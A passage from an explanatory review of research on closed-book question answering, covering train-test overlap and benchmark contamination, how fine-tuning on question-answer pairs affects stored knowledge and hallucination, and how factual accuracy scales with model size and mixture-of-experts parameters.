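However, the two models differ in more than size. They learned from different text, and T5-11B had extra pretraining on sentences with names and dates removed, which made it better at this task. It also trained on the development questions, which added about 10% more labelled data. Lewis and colleagues did not check those questions for twins, so some of its 9.4 could come from them.

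Questions with unseen answers are also harder for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Common answers, such as countries, small numbers and famous people, are likely to appear somewhere in 79,000 examples, so the unseen answers are mostly obscure. In *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by sorting questions by their wording. They broke each question into its question word, verb, named entities and other details. A question counts as a new combination if all of its parts occur in training but never together, and as a new-entity question if it names something that no training question mentions. Four annotators checked the results.

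| Natural Questions test questions | Number | BART | T5-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 837 | 76.3 | 81.5 |
| New combination | 1,105 | 5.9 | 17.5 |
| New entity | 597 | 3.4 | 12.6 |

The drop from repeated to new questions is as steep as before, so obscure answers can't be the main reason. T5-11B again scores several times higher than BART on new questions.

Liu and colleagues suspect that models often answer new questions with answers from similar training questions. In their tests, 63% of T5-11B's answers to questions with new combinations, and 53% of its answers to questions with new entities, also occur in the training data. But Lewis and colleagues' figures suggest that about 46% of the correct answers to non-repeated questions occur there too, so this overlap is weaker evidence than it looks.

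The case is clearer for BART on WebQuestions. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that 88.5% of BART's answers appeared among the training answers, compared with only 59.3% of the correct answers to the test questions. Of the 609 questions BART got right, 604 had answers it had seen in training. It assembled the other five answers from words in the training answers and the question.

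### Test questions in the pretraining text

T5-11B presumably learned most of its correct answers to new questions in pretraining. It could have learned them from ordinary text that states the facts, but the pretraining text could also have included the test questions with their answers. This second case, called contamination, would make a model look more knowledgeable than it is.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) flagged 52% of Natural Questions as contaminated because similar text occurs in the pretraining data. The estimated gain from contamination, which is the score on the whole dataset minus the score on the unflagged part, was at most 1.6 points for any of three model sizes. A likely reason the gain is so small is that a question can share a run of common words with a web page that doesn't answer it.

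Contamination can have a much larger effect on other tests. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) estimates gains of 18% on HumanEval, a programming test, and 25% on Big Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, for the largest Llama model it covers. Larger models often gained more from the same leaked examples. If that also happened on a factual test, it would exaggerate the benefit of model size.

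For closed-book questions, it matters what exactly the overlap consists of. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web, for 24 benchmarks. They cut each test item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and calculated

η = (strings that occur in the text) / (all strings)

They called an item "dirty" if η was at least 80%, and found contamination of up to 40% in SQuAD. But for reading-comprehension tests, they searched for the passages, not the questions. The SQuAD figure therefore mainly shows that the web contains many of the Wikipedia paragraphs behind the dataset, and a closed-book model is supposed to learn its facts from such paragraphs. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) also points out that overlap isn't always a flaw, and that developers measure it so differently that their figures are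 hard to compare.

Newer factual benchmarks are designed to prevent repetition and leaks. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) contains 1,000 questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, with near-duplicates and questions that relied on the same source removed. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes 2,104 closed-book questions, half of them private. Private questions help because published tests do leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents a pretrained model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, that answers a test question and then writes out more questions from that test, in order and with their answers. Its examples come from OpenBookQA, a science test, and GSM8K, a mathematics test, so they don't show that factual benchmarks have leaked in the same way.

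### More examples without the repeats

The first claim of the hypothesis, that more labelled examples do not improve closed-book answers, is wrong for full training sets if it refers to the total score. A narrower claim is that labels don't help with facts they don't contain. BART's results support this for questions whose answers never occur in training. It scored 0.8 on those questions after training on the full set, so the labels can't have added more than 0.8 points. They could have added more to T5-11B's score of 9.4, but nobody scored it on the same questions after 2,048 examples.

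Labels may help a model answer new questions without supplying the fact, when the answers appear elsewhere in the training set. The nearest-neighbour system got 7.0% of these questions right, although none of its stored questions asked the same thing. A model can learn from the training set which answers are likely and which kinds of question they tend to go with.

Labels can also teach a model new facts if there are enough of them. For *PAQ*, Lewis, Wu and colleagues (2021) generated 65 million question-answer pairs from Wikipedia, about 800 times as many as Natural Questions has. One model picked likely answers in a passage and another wrote questions for them. An open-book system then tried each question without being told which passage it came from, and the team kept the pair only if the system's answer matched.

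| BART's training data | Total | Twin in Natural Questions training set | New question, known answer | Unseen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Natural Questions and PAQ | 28.2 | 52.8 | 24.4 | 9.4 |
| The same, then Natural Questions again | 32.7 | 69.8 | 22.2 | 7.5 |

The score on unseen answers rose from 0.8 to 9.4, the same as T5-11B's. But these answers are unseen only with respect to Natural Questions. PAQ contains over 90% of the answers in the Natural Questions validation set and 9% of the test questions word for word. Fine-tuning on PAQ therefore taught BART facts from Wikipedia, but BART retained only some of them. A system that looked up the pairs instead of memorising them scored 26.0 on the same group. The last row also suggests that BART had little spare capacity, since another round of training on Natural Questions improved its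 memory of those questions but made it forget some of what it had learned from PAQ.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, removed the overlap between training and test questions before testing. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on up to 10,000 questions per dataset. For each test question, a program found the most similar training questions, and a larger language model judged whether any of them asked for the same fact. If so, the researchers dropped the test question. A language model also graded the answers, so the scores aren't comparable with exact-match scores.

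| Dataset | Training questions | Test questions dropped | Change in accuracy (Llama / OLMo / Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 10,000 | 310 of 3,610 | −0.7 / +2.6 / +2.3 |
| TriviaQA | 10,000 | 511 of 11,313 | −1.2 / +2.8 / +2.4 |
| PopQA | 5,000 | 322 of 9,011 | +6.0 / +4.7 / +5.1 |
| SimpleQA | 2,000 | 6 of 2,198 | 0.0 / +0.3 / −0.2 |

With repeated questions removed, training on 10,000 labels changed accuracy on Natural Questions and TriviaQA by less than three points, while accuracy on the training questions rose quickly. But accuracy rose by about five points on PopQA, which asks about lesser-known people and things. Yang and colleagues used one training-set size per dataset, so their experiment doesn't show whether 79,000 labels would improve accuracy more than 10,000 when repeats are removed.

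Yang and colleagues also used the same labelled questions for reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to each question and training makes the correct ones more likely. This raised Llama's accuracy on the filtered Natural Questions test from 30.2% to 46.4%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 29.5%. Labelled examples can therefore improve answers about facts they do not contain, and even the narrower version of the claim holds at most for ordinary fine-tuning.

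## What does fine-tuning on question-answer pairs teach a modern model?

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, and a question can have many continuations. After "Where is Benedict located?", it might write another question, a paragraph about the town, or just "Minnesota". The reference answer in EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions about people, places and works, is "Hubbard County", so exact match would give all three replies zero. A few labelled examples can teach the model to keep the reply short, give the right type of answer, and draw on whatever it has stored about the subject. Each example also contains a fact that the model may or may not have already stored.

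### Examples in the prompt

Examples in the prompt can do much of this without fine-tuning, as GPT-3's gains on Natural Questions and WebQuestions showed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* compares GPT-3's scores with those of T5-11B after fine-tuning on the full training sets. On WebQuestions, GPT-3 with a few dozen examples in the prompt beat the standard T5-11B, which scored 37.4, but not the version with extra pretraining on names and dates, which scored 44.7. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat that version's 60.5 even without examples. The version with extra pretraining also beat GPT-3 on Natural Questions, but most of its correct answers there were to test questions that repeat ones in its training set, and a prompt with a few dozen examples contains almost none of those.

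The choice of examples also affects which facts a model produces. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S with ten different prompts, each containing four examples of the same kind of question. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers drawn at random according to the model's probabilities, or 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four classes:

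| Class | When the model answers correctly | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most probable answer, with all ten prompts | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Most probable answer, with some of the prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Only in some of the random draws | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
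| Unknown | Never | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

For almost a quarter of the questions, then, whether the model answered correctly depended on which four examples were in the prompt. When asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model correctly answered Punta Gorda with some prompts, but with others it answered Belmopan, the national capital. The examples were about other places, so they can't have supplied the name Punta Gorda and only made the model more or less likely to produce it.

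### Sixty examples

Fine-tuning needs few examples too. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *60 Data Points are Sufficient to Fine-Tune LLMs for Question-Answering*, trained four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on sets ranging from 60 questions to all the available data. The questions covered 12 topics about places. Most of the models scored at or near their best with 60 examples, five per topic. At 16 examples per step and a single pass through the data, this takes only four training steps.

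Before fine-tuning, Ye and colleagues measured how well each model knew each fact. For the fact that Painblanc is in France, the model had to complete 21 differently worded sentences, ten times each, and its score was

R = (correct completions) / (21 × 10)

They sorted the facts by this score into five groups, called here unknown (R = 0), barely known (up to 25%), half-known (25% to 50%), mostly known (50% to 75%) and well known (above 75%).

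After training on 60 mostly known facts, Qwen-2-7B answered 95% of the test questions about well-known facts, 22% of those about barely known facts and 0.5% of those about unknown ones. Ye and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning activates knowledge from pretraining, which would explain why so few training steps are enough. After training on 60 unknown facts instead, the model answered only 73% of the well-known questions but 7.9% of the unknown ones. The 60 training facts can't have contained that many answers, and some of the gain probably comes from lucky guesses, since many of the answers are country names.

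### What happens to facts the model doesn't know

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions to test how unfamiliar facts affect the model over longer training. The test questions covered other facts, so the model could answer them only from knowledge stored before fine-tuning.

It learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the rest. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. At that point, the Unknown examples were harmless, and removing them from the training set hardly changed the result. After 50 passes, the model had learned every example, and accuracy was lower the more Unknown examples there were. A straight-line formula describes the pattern well:

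accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned / all examples)

For a dataset with equal numbers of known and Unknown examples, this gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65 ≈ 40.6 once the model has learned only the known half, and about 36.4 once it has learned everything. The predicted loss of 4.2 points matches the measured drop on such a dataset, from a peak of 43.0 to 38.8 after 50 passes. The harm also spread to kinds of question absent from training, where the coefficient for Unknown examples was −3.0, so learning where an obscure town is can make a model worse at naming the founder of a company.

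One remedy is to replace the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". When Gekhman and colleagues did this, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Correct answers therefore fell from 43% of all questions to about 36%, but wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Accuracy on the questions the model answered also no longer fell with further training.

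A model trained only on MaybeKnown examples scored 43.6, while one trained only on HighlyKnown examples, the best-known facts, scored 40.5. Most of the difference came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 69.9 with MaybeKnown training and 60.1 with HighlyKnown training. Both training sets use the same format, so Gekhman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches more than style, contrary to a strict reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis. MaybeKnown examples probably help more because the model can still learn to prefer the right answer to close competitors, whereas HighlyKnown examples leave little to correct.

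*Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports a similar effect from a different kind of data. After fine-tuning on reworded questions, Qwen3-8B more often gave the right answer to every wording of a question. The gain came mainly from questions that the model could already answer in some wordings.

### From 240 to 1,920 examples

Gekhman and colleagues list as a limitation that they tested only one model, PaLM 2-S. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, tested five others: LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3 with 8 and 70 billion. They sorted facts into the same five groups as in 2024 and trained on one group at a time, again with a single pass through the data. The final score is the plain average of the accuracies on the five groups of test questions.

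The LLaMA-3 models did best with 240 examples. The best number for the LLaMA-2 models varied, but they also got worse with more examples than that. The difference between 60 examples in 2024 and 240 in 2025 probably doesn't mean much, since the batch size and the topics also changed.

These are the accuracies of LLaMA-3-8B after 1,920 examples:

| Test questions | Tuned on unknown facts | Tuned on half-known facts | Tuned on well-known facts |
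|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Barely known | 16.1 | 36.6 | 24.3 |
| Half-known | 55.0 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Mostly known | 71.1 | 84.0 | 83.3 |
| Well known | 83.5 | 90.7 | 93.2 |
| Average | 45.5 | 57.5 | 53.9 |
| Average on other topics | 46.2 | 53.7 | 50.3 |

Tuning on half-known facts gave the best average score, much as tuning on MaybeKnown examples did for PaLM 2-S. This average weights each group of test questions equally, although more than 60% of the questions are unknown or barely known. Weighting the groups by size lowers the scores to about 31 for the model tuned on unknown facts and 44 for the one tuned on half-known facts, but the gap between them stays about the same.

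The paper's reported loss of up to 14% from using 1,920 examples instead of 240 reflects both the number of examples and how well the model knew the facts in them. It compares 1,920 unknown facts with 240 half-known ones, a difference of 13.7 points. When both sets consist of unknown facts, the loss is 8.9 points. For half-known facts, the published differences imply a loss of only about 1.6 points. In a separate set of runs, 1,920 well-known facts gave a slightly higher score than 240, 55.2 against 54.0. Extra examples therefore caused large losses mainly when the model didn't know the facts in them.

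Besides causing this damage, tuning on unknown facts taught the model very little. After one pass through 1,920 unknown facts, LLaMA-3-8B answered 16.6% of the questions it had trained on. It also answered 1.8% of the unknown test questions, which it had not trained on, so training probably taught it fewer than 300 facts. The larger LLaMA-3-70B was no better protected from the damage, averaging 40.8 after tuning on unknown facts and 54.9 after tuning on half-known ones.

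### Undoing the parameter changes

To find out what had gone wrong inside the models, Ye and colleagues compared each parameter's value before fine-tuning, p, with its value afterwards, s:

r = |s − p| / |p|

They then restored the pretrained values of the parameters with the largest relative change r and tested LLaMA-3-8B again. The table gives the average scores after tuning on 1,920 examples.

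| Share of parameters reset | Tuned on unknown facts | Tuned on half-known facts | Tuned on well-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 58.8 | 55.2 |
| 5% | 49.9 | 61.1 | 57.3 |
| 20% | 54.8 | 62.2 | 58.7 |
| 40% | 55.4 | 60.0 | 56.5 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Resetting 20% of the parameters improved all three models, and the one tuned on unknown facts gained almost 10 points. Those 20% account for about 92% of the total relative change, which is the basis for the claim that up to 90% of the updates are unnecessary. The claim does not mean that 90% of the parameters could be reset, since resetting 60% destroyed every model's performance. Relative change also gives a lot of weight to parameters that started near zero, because even a tiny change to them is relatively large.

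Resetting can also do harm. For a model tuned on 240 well-known facts, resetting 20% of the parameters lowered the score from 54.0 to 46.5. But after resetting, the model tuned on 1,920 unknown facts kept most of the little it had learned, with accuracy on its training questions falling only from 16.6% to 15.2%. Much of the harm to its old knowledge was therefore not necessary for learning the new facts.

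### Why new facts damage old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the PaLM 2-S experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and held out other HighlyKnown facts to test whether the models would forget them. Within one or two passes through the training data, the smallest model had learned the question format and answered 93% of the held-out questions. Its accuracy on those questions then fell by about 15 points as it learned the Unknown facts.

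Learning the trained facts and improving on others are thus separate outcomes, and in three experiments they moved in opposite directions:

| Training | New facts in the training set (%) | Well-known facts outside it (%) | Well-known facts outside it, after training only on well-known facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, one pass through unknown facts (Ye and colleagues, 2025) | 16.6 | 83.5 | 93.2 |
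| PaLM 2-S, 50 passes through unknown facts (Gekhman and colleagues) | 100 | 55.8 | 98.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-1.5B, half known and half unknown facts (Kaplan and colleagues) | 94.6 | 78.0 | 95.8 |

Fine-tuning PaLM 2-S on new facts taught it almost nothing about other facts it lacked. It memorised all the new facts but answered only 3.2% of the unknown questions outside its training set.

The model might forget because it is learning to answer whether or not it knows the answer, because it is running out of room, or because similar subjects interfere with each other. Kaplan and colleagues tested the third explanation by inventing places and assigning them to real countries. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, its score on held-out facts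 about real places fell by 39 points after training on the name-like places and by at most 4 after training on the random identifiers. A general habit of guessing or a shortage of room would not easily explain such a large difference.

They account for it by treating the model as a memory that links a vector for each subject, its key k, to an answer. Training on the fact that subject j has answer a changes the score of a candidate answer y for another subject h by

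δ = η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, u_y and u_a are vectors for the two answers, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The last factor is large for Bergadena and Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. If this happens often enough, "Greece" overtakes "Italy". A random identifier has a key less similar to Milan's, so learning about it changes Milan's scores much less. As the formula predicts, names that mixed real pieces with random ones caused intermediate losses.

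Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major, and taught a model about some of them before fine-tuning. When they replaced all the training questions of one type, such as those about majors, with questions about unknown people, the model's accuracy on that type fell by more than half for people it knew. Keeping some known people in the mix made the drop smaller. After training on unknown people, the model gave less weight to the name in the question, and adding a small number of known facts near the end of training largely reversed this. The two explanations may both be partly right, but question wording alone can't explain why Bergadena did more damage than Loc_fcfb46ee.

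Kaplan and colleagues also showed that a model can learn the task without learning the new facts. A language model's attention layers pass information between words, and its feed-forward layers process each word's representation separately. When they trained only the attention layers, the model answered 94.6% of the known training questions, 1.0% of the unknown ones and 93.1% of the held-out ones. To teach the model new facts with less forgetting, they added a penalty for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model, trained for one pass on known facts. The model then learned nearly as many new facts as without the penalty, and forgetting fell from about 15 points to 2.

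### When labelled pairs do add facts

Models learn unknown facts slowly, but question-answer pairs were among the most effective formats for teaching them in *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025). The study fine-tuned nearly 700 versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash on facts about real and invented subjects, presented as question-answer pairs, encyclopedia-style articles or worked reasoning. Question-answer pairs beat articles even when the test was to fill a gap in an article. By contrast, in the same study, Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its training cutoff answered only 11% of questions about them.

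Their models also had much more material to learn from than LLaMA-3-8B, which saw each of its unknown facts once. They had about 10,000 characters for each fact, enough for dozens of questions and answers. Even so, their accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, although the training text grew in proportion. Numbers were harder to learn than categories. For example, a model might output 912 as the number of donors to a campaign when the right figure was 578, so that only the order of magnitude was correct.

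*Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports less favourable results. Its fine-tuned models answered up to 80% of questions similar to their training data, but none about newly introduced subjects with uncommon names.

A model can also learn a fact from a pair without being able to use it elsewhere. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters facts about biomedicine and academic research. The models could answer at most 6% of questions about these facts beforehand and at least 97% afterwards. One pair might contain the fact that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo, and another that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The models correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that required two such facts together, such as which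 drug targets genes expressed in the embryo.

Dai and colleagues then copied a model's internal representation of the question's subject from one layer to another, without adding any information. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions rose to between 18% and 54%. So in many of the failures, the model had stored the necessary information, but it wasn't available at the layers that had to combine the two facts.

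## How does accuracy change as models grow?

Kirstain and colleagues' largest model had 3 billion parameters, too few to show whether accuracy keeps rising with size or levels off. Roberts and colleagues had already gone further, to 11 billion. They fine-tuned T5 at four sizes on the full training sets and measured exact match:

| T5 parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA (development) |
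|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 23.8 |
| 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 28.7 |
| 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.3 |
| Average gain per tenfold increase | 3.9 | 5.5 | 10.9 |

Accuracy rose with each increase in model size on all three datasets, and on TriviaQA each gain was larger than the last. The original T5 models had seen some labelled tasks in pretraining, but this doesn't explain the rise, because T5 1.1, which was pretrained only on unlabelled text, also improved with size. It scored 24.2, 28.5, 36.0 and 42.9 on TriviaQA at similar sizes.

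GPT-3 extended the range to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it at eight sizes, all on the same amount of text. These are the scores for four of them, with up to 64 examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning:

| GPT-3 parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 1.7 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 9.7 | 19.6 | 32.1 |
| 13 billion | 21.0 | 33.5 | 57.5 |
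| 175 billion | 29.9 | 41.5 | 71.2 |
| Average gain per tenfold increase | 9.0 | 11.5 | 20.4 |

Size made about twice as much difference to accuracy for GPT-3 as for T5. The smallest T5 already scored 25.9, while the smallest GPT-3 scored near zero. Much of this gap is probably due to test questions that repeat training questions, since fine-tuning lets even a small T5 memorise their answers.

GPT-3's TriviaQA score rose by 25 points with each of the first two tenfold increases in model size and by 14 with the third. Some slowing was inevitable, because another two gains of 25 points after the first two would have taken the score past 100.

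Accuracy also depends on how a model is pretrained. The 100,000 extra steps of pretraining on names and dates raised T5-11B's TriviaQA development score from 42.3 to 51.0. At T5's average rate of improvement with size, a model would have to be about six times larger to gain as much.

### What a tenfold increase in size buys

The widest comparison so far is *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026). Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tested 201 models on 1,400 factual questions and used 93 of them to relate accuracy to size. These 93 are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and their published sizes range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

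About 40% of the questions come from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, and many of these ask when an institution was founded. GPT-5 wrote 401 more questions. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and for one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them, so a model can't get full marks by guessing a popular field. Li excluded questions that a model could answer by calculation.

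Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 by testing six reference models of increasing size on them. Each question went into the tier of the smallest model that answered it correctly, and the seventh tier holds the questions that all six got wrong.

| Tier | Reference model | Example | Gain per tenfold increase in size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | What is the capital of Norway? (Oslo) | 7.2 |
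| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Who composed the Enigma Variations? (Edward Elgar) | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | When was Hunan Normal University founded? (1938) | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | When was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? (1980) | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? (1810) | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | When was the Museu da Misericórdia founded? (2006) | 7.7 |
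| 7 | None | In what country is Tadekho Hill? (Canada) | 2.2 |

A correct answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or a refusal scores nothing. Naming a researcher's field without any supporting detail earns half a point. A model's accuracy is the average of its seven tier scores. After removing 89 questions with ambiguous names or faulty answers, Li fitted a straight line:

accuracy (%) = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀ N

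Here N is the number of parameters in billions. The line predicts 24% accuracy for a model with 1 billion parameters, 40% for 10 billion, 56% for 100 billion and 72% for a trillion. Differences in size account for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.91).

A tenfold increase in parameters raises accuracy by about 16 points, or about 220 more correct answers out of 1,400. A model with 10 billion parameters needs 90 billion more for that gain, while one with 100 billion needs 900 billion more. At any size, one extra point requires about 16% more parameters.

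The new answers come from different tiers as models grow. Li describes accuracy on tier i with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy_i = L_i / (1 + exp(−k_i (log N − m_i)))

L_i is the highest accuracy the curve reaches, k_i sets its steepness, and m_i is the value of log N at which accuracy is half of L_i. As models grow, they first improve mostly on easy questions. Once they can answer nearly all of those, further growth mostly improves accuracy on the next tier. The average of seven such curves, each starting to rise where the previous one flattens out, is close to a straight line.

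### Why the line is straight

Accuracy can rise in a straight line against the logarithm of model size even if large models store facts as efficiently as small ones. Li's explanation starts from Zipf's law, under which the second most common item appears about half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Larger models learn less common facts. But Zipf's law alone doesn't produce a logarithm, because a model with ten times the parameters might store ten times as many facts. The logarithm also depends on which facts the test asks about.

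Suppose, for illustration, that a model knows the R most frequently mentioned facts out of F, and that the test asks about each fact in proportion to its mentions. Its score is then

score = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/R) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/F) ≈ ln R / ln F

If there are a billion facts in all, storing ten times as many adds ln 10 / ln 10⁹ = 1/9, or about 11 percentage points, to the score, however many the model stored before. Going from one fact to a thousand therefore adds as much to the score as going from a million to a billion, since both are thousandfold increases. The number of facts stored can thus grow in proportion to model size while the score grows only with the logarithm of size.

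Li's test instead has equal numbers of questions in each tier, and each tier boundary is at a model size 4 to 15 times the previous one. Under the sorting rule, the reference model for tier 1 should answer the questions in one of the seven tiers, the model for tier 2 should answer those in two, and so on. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the sixth reference model, should therefore score 6/7, or 85.7%, and it scored 85.6%. A line through the expected scores of the five open reference models rises by about 17 points per tenfold increase in size, close to the 15.9 that Li measured. The slope therefore depends as much on where Li placed the tier boundaries as on how language models learn.

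The sorting rule doesn't determine the scores of the other 88 open models, so the main evidence that size affects accuracy is that these models lie near the same line. When Li inverted the line to estimate a model's size from its accuracy, the 90% prediction interval ran from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate, which corresponds to about 8 points of accuracy above or below the line. Some models are further from the line. Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters but scored like a typical model with 18 billion, while Nvidia's Nemotron-70B scored like one with 490 billion.

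### Did the test favour large models?

Li dropped any candidate question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one missed, on the grounds that such questions are probably ambiguous. Some surely are, but others may be about facts that a small model happened to learn and a larger one did not. Dropping those questions removes evidence against an effect of size.

The filter removed about 15% of the candidates, which limits how much it can have distorted the result. If accuracy on the dropped questions did not depend on model size, adding them back would lower the slope from 15.9 to about 13.5 points. If accuracy on them fell with size as steeply as it rises on the others, the slope would still be about 11 points. The filter would also have removed far more candidates if size were irrelevant. If six reference models answered at random, each with an even chance of being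 right, only 7 of the 64 possible patterns of right and wrong answers would pass, or 11%, compared with the 85% of candidates that actually passed. This comparison is crude, because some questions are easy for every model and others are hard for every model.

Li also left some models out of the fit because they refused too many questions or because later training had damaged their performance. These exclusions may be justified, but they make size look like a better predictor than it would be for a random selection of models.

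*Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) reproduced the first version of the study and found more serious problems. That version subtracted a point for each wrong answer. According to its text, tier scores could go below zero, but the code raised negative scores to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more often, and made the line flatter. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or incorrect, including a quarter of those about researchers. In some cases, several researchers shared the name in the question.

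The corrections mattered most for closed models, whose sizes Li had estimated from their accuracy. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers and estimates that GPT-5.5 has between 1.5 and 15 trillion parameters. These estimates assume that size determines accuracy, so they can't be used as evidence that it does.

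The relationship between accuracy and size in open models held without the floor at zero, but it was weaker, with R² falling from 0.92 to 0.82. Both this reanalysis and Li's own test, which left out one model at a time, used questions that had already passed the filter, so neither removes the filter's effect.

Tests built without Li's filter are a better check. GPT-3's scores on TriviaQA rose steeply with model size, and quiz writers had chosen those questions before any of these models existed. Li also collected developers' published scores for ten open models on SimpleQA, which was built without the filter, and model size accounted for 90% of the variation. However, ten models is a small sample, and developers choose which scores to publish.

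### Total or active parameters?

The size of a mixture-of-experts model can mean its total parameters or its active parameters. Some layers in these models consist of many separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The total parameters include every expert and determine how much memory the model needs. The active parameters are those the model uses for a given token, and they largely determine how much computation it does per token.

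If facts are spread across all the experts, total parameters should predict accuracy better than active parameters do. Li found this for 41 mixture-of-experts models, with an R² of 0.67 for total parameters and 0.41 for active ones. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that part of this gap is a statistical artefact, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range lowers R² even if the underlying relationship is just as strong. In the first version of the study, estimates of a model's size from its accuracy were typically off by a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones, a much smaller difference than the one in R².

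A comparison with ordinary models, which use all their parameters for every token, is more convincing. Li fitted separate lines to the two kinds of model:

| Models | Accuracy at 1 billion parameters | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5 | 15.1 |
| Mixture-of-experts, by total parameters | 28.2 | 14.5 |
| Mixture-of-experts, by active parameters | 45.3 | 14.4 |

Mixture-of-experts models score only 2 to 4 points above ordinary models with the same total number of parameters, but about 20 points above ordinary models with the same number of active parameters. A mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion active parameters would be expected to reach 64%, compared with 44% for an ordinary model with 20 billion parameters. The extra experts therefore seem to hold a lot of factual knowledge, even though most of them are inactive at any moment. The narrow range of active parameters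 can't explain a gap this large, but newer training text might explain some of it if mixture-of-experts models tend to be more recent.

### Do newer models know more for their size?

Language models have improved quickly at a given size on many tests. The "densing law" describes this as a regular trend in which the number of parameters needed for a given level of capability halves about every 3.5 months. To see whether factual knowledge follows the same trend, Li added release dates to the analysis of 100 open models, published between September 2023 and June 2026:

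accuracy = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ × months

β₂ is the monthly change in accuracy for models of the same size. If the densing law held for facts, a model would gain as much in 3.5 months as it would from doubling in size. With the fitted value of β₁, 14.9 points per tenfold increase, this gives

β₂ = 14.9 × log₁₀ 2 / 3.5 ≈ 1.3 points a month

The measured value was 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is far below the prediction and not clearly different from zero. There may still have been progress. At the top of the interval, accuracy would rise by 4 points a year, as much as from making a model 1.8 times larger.

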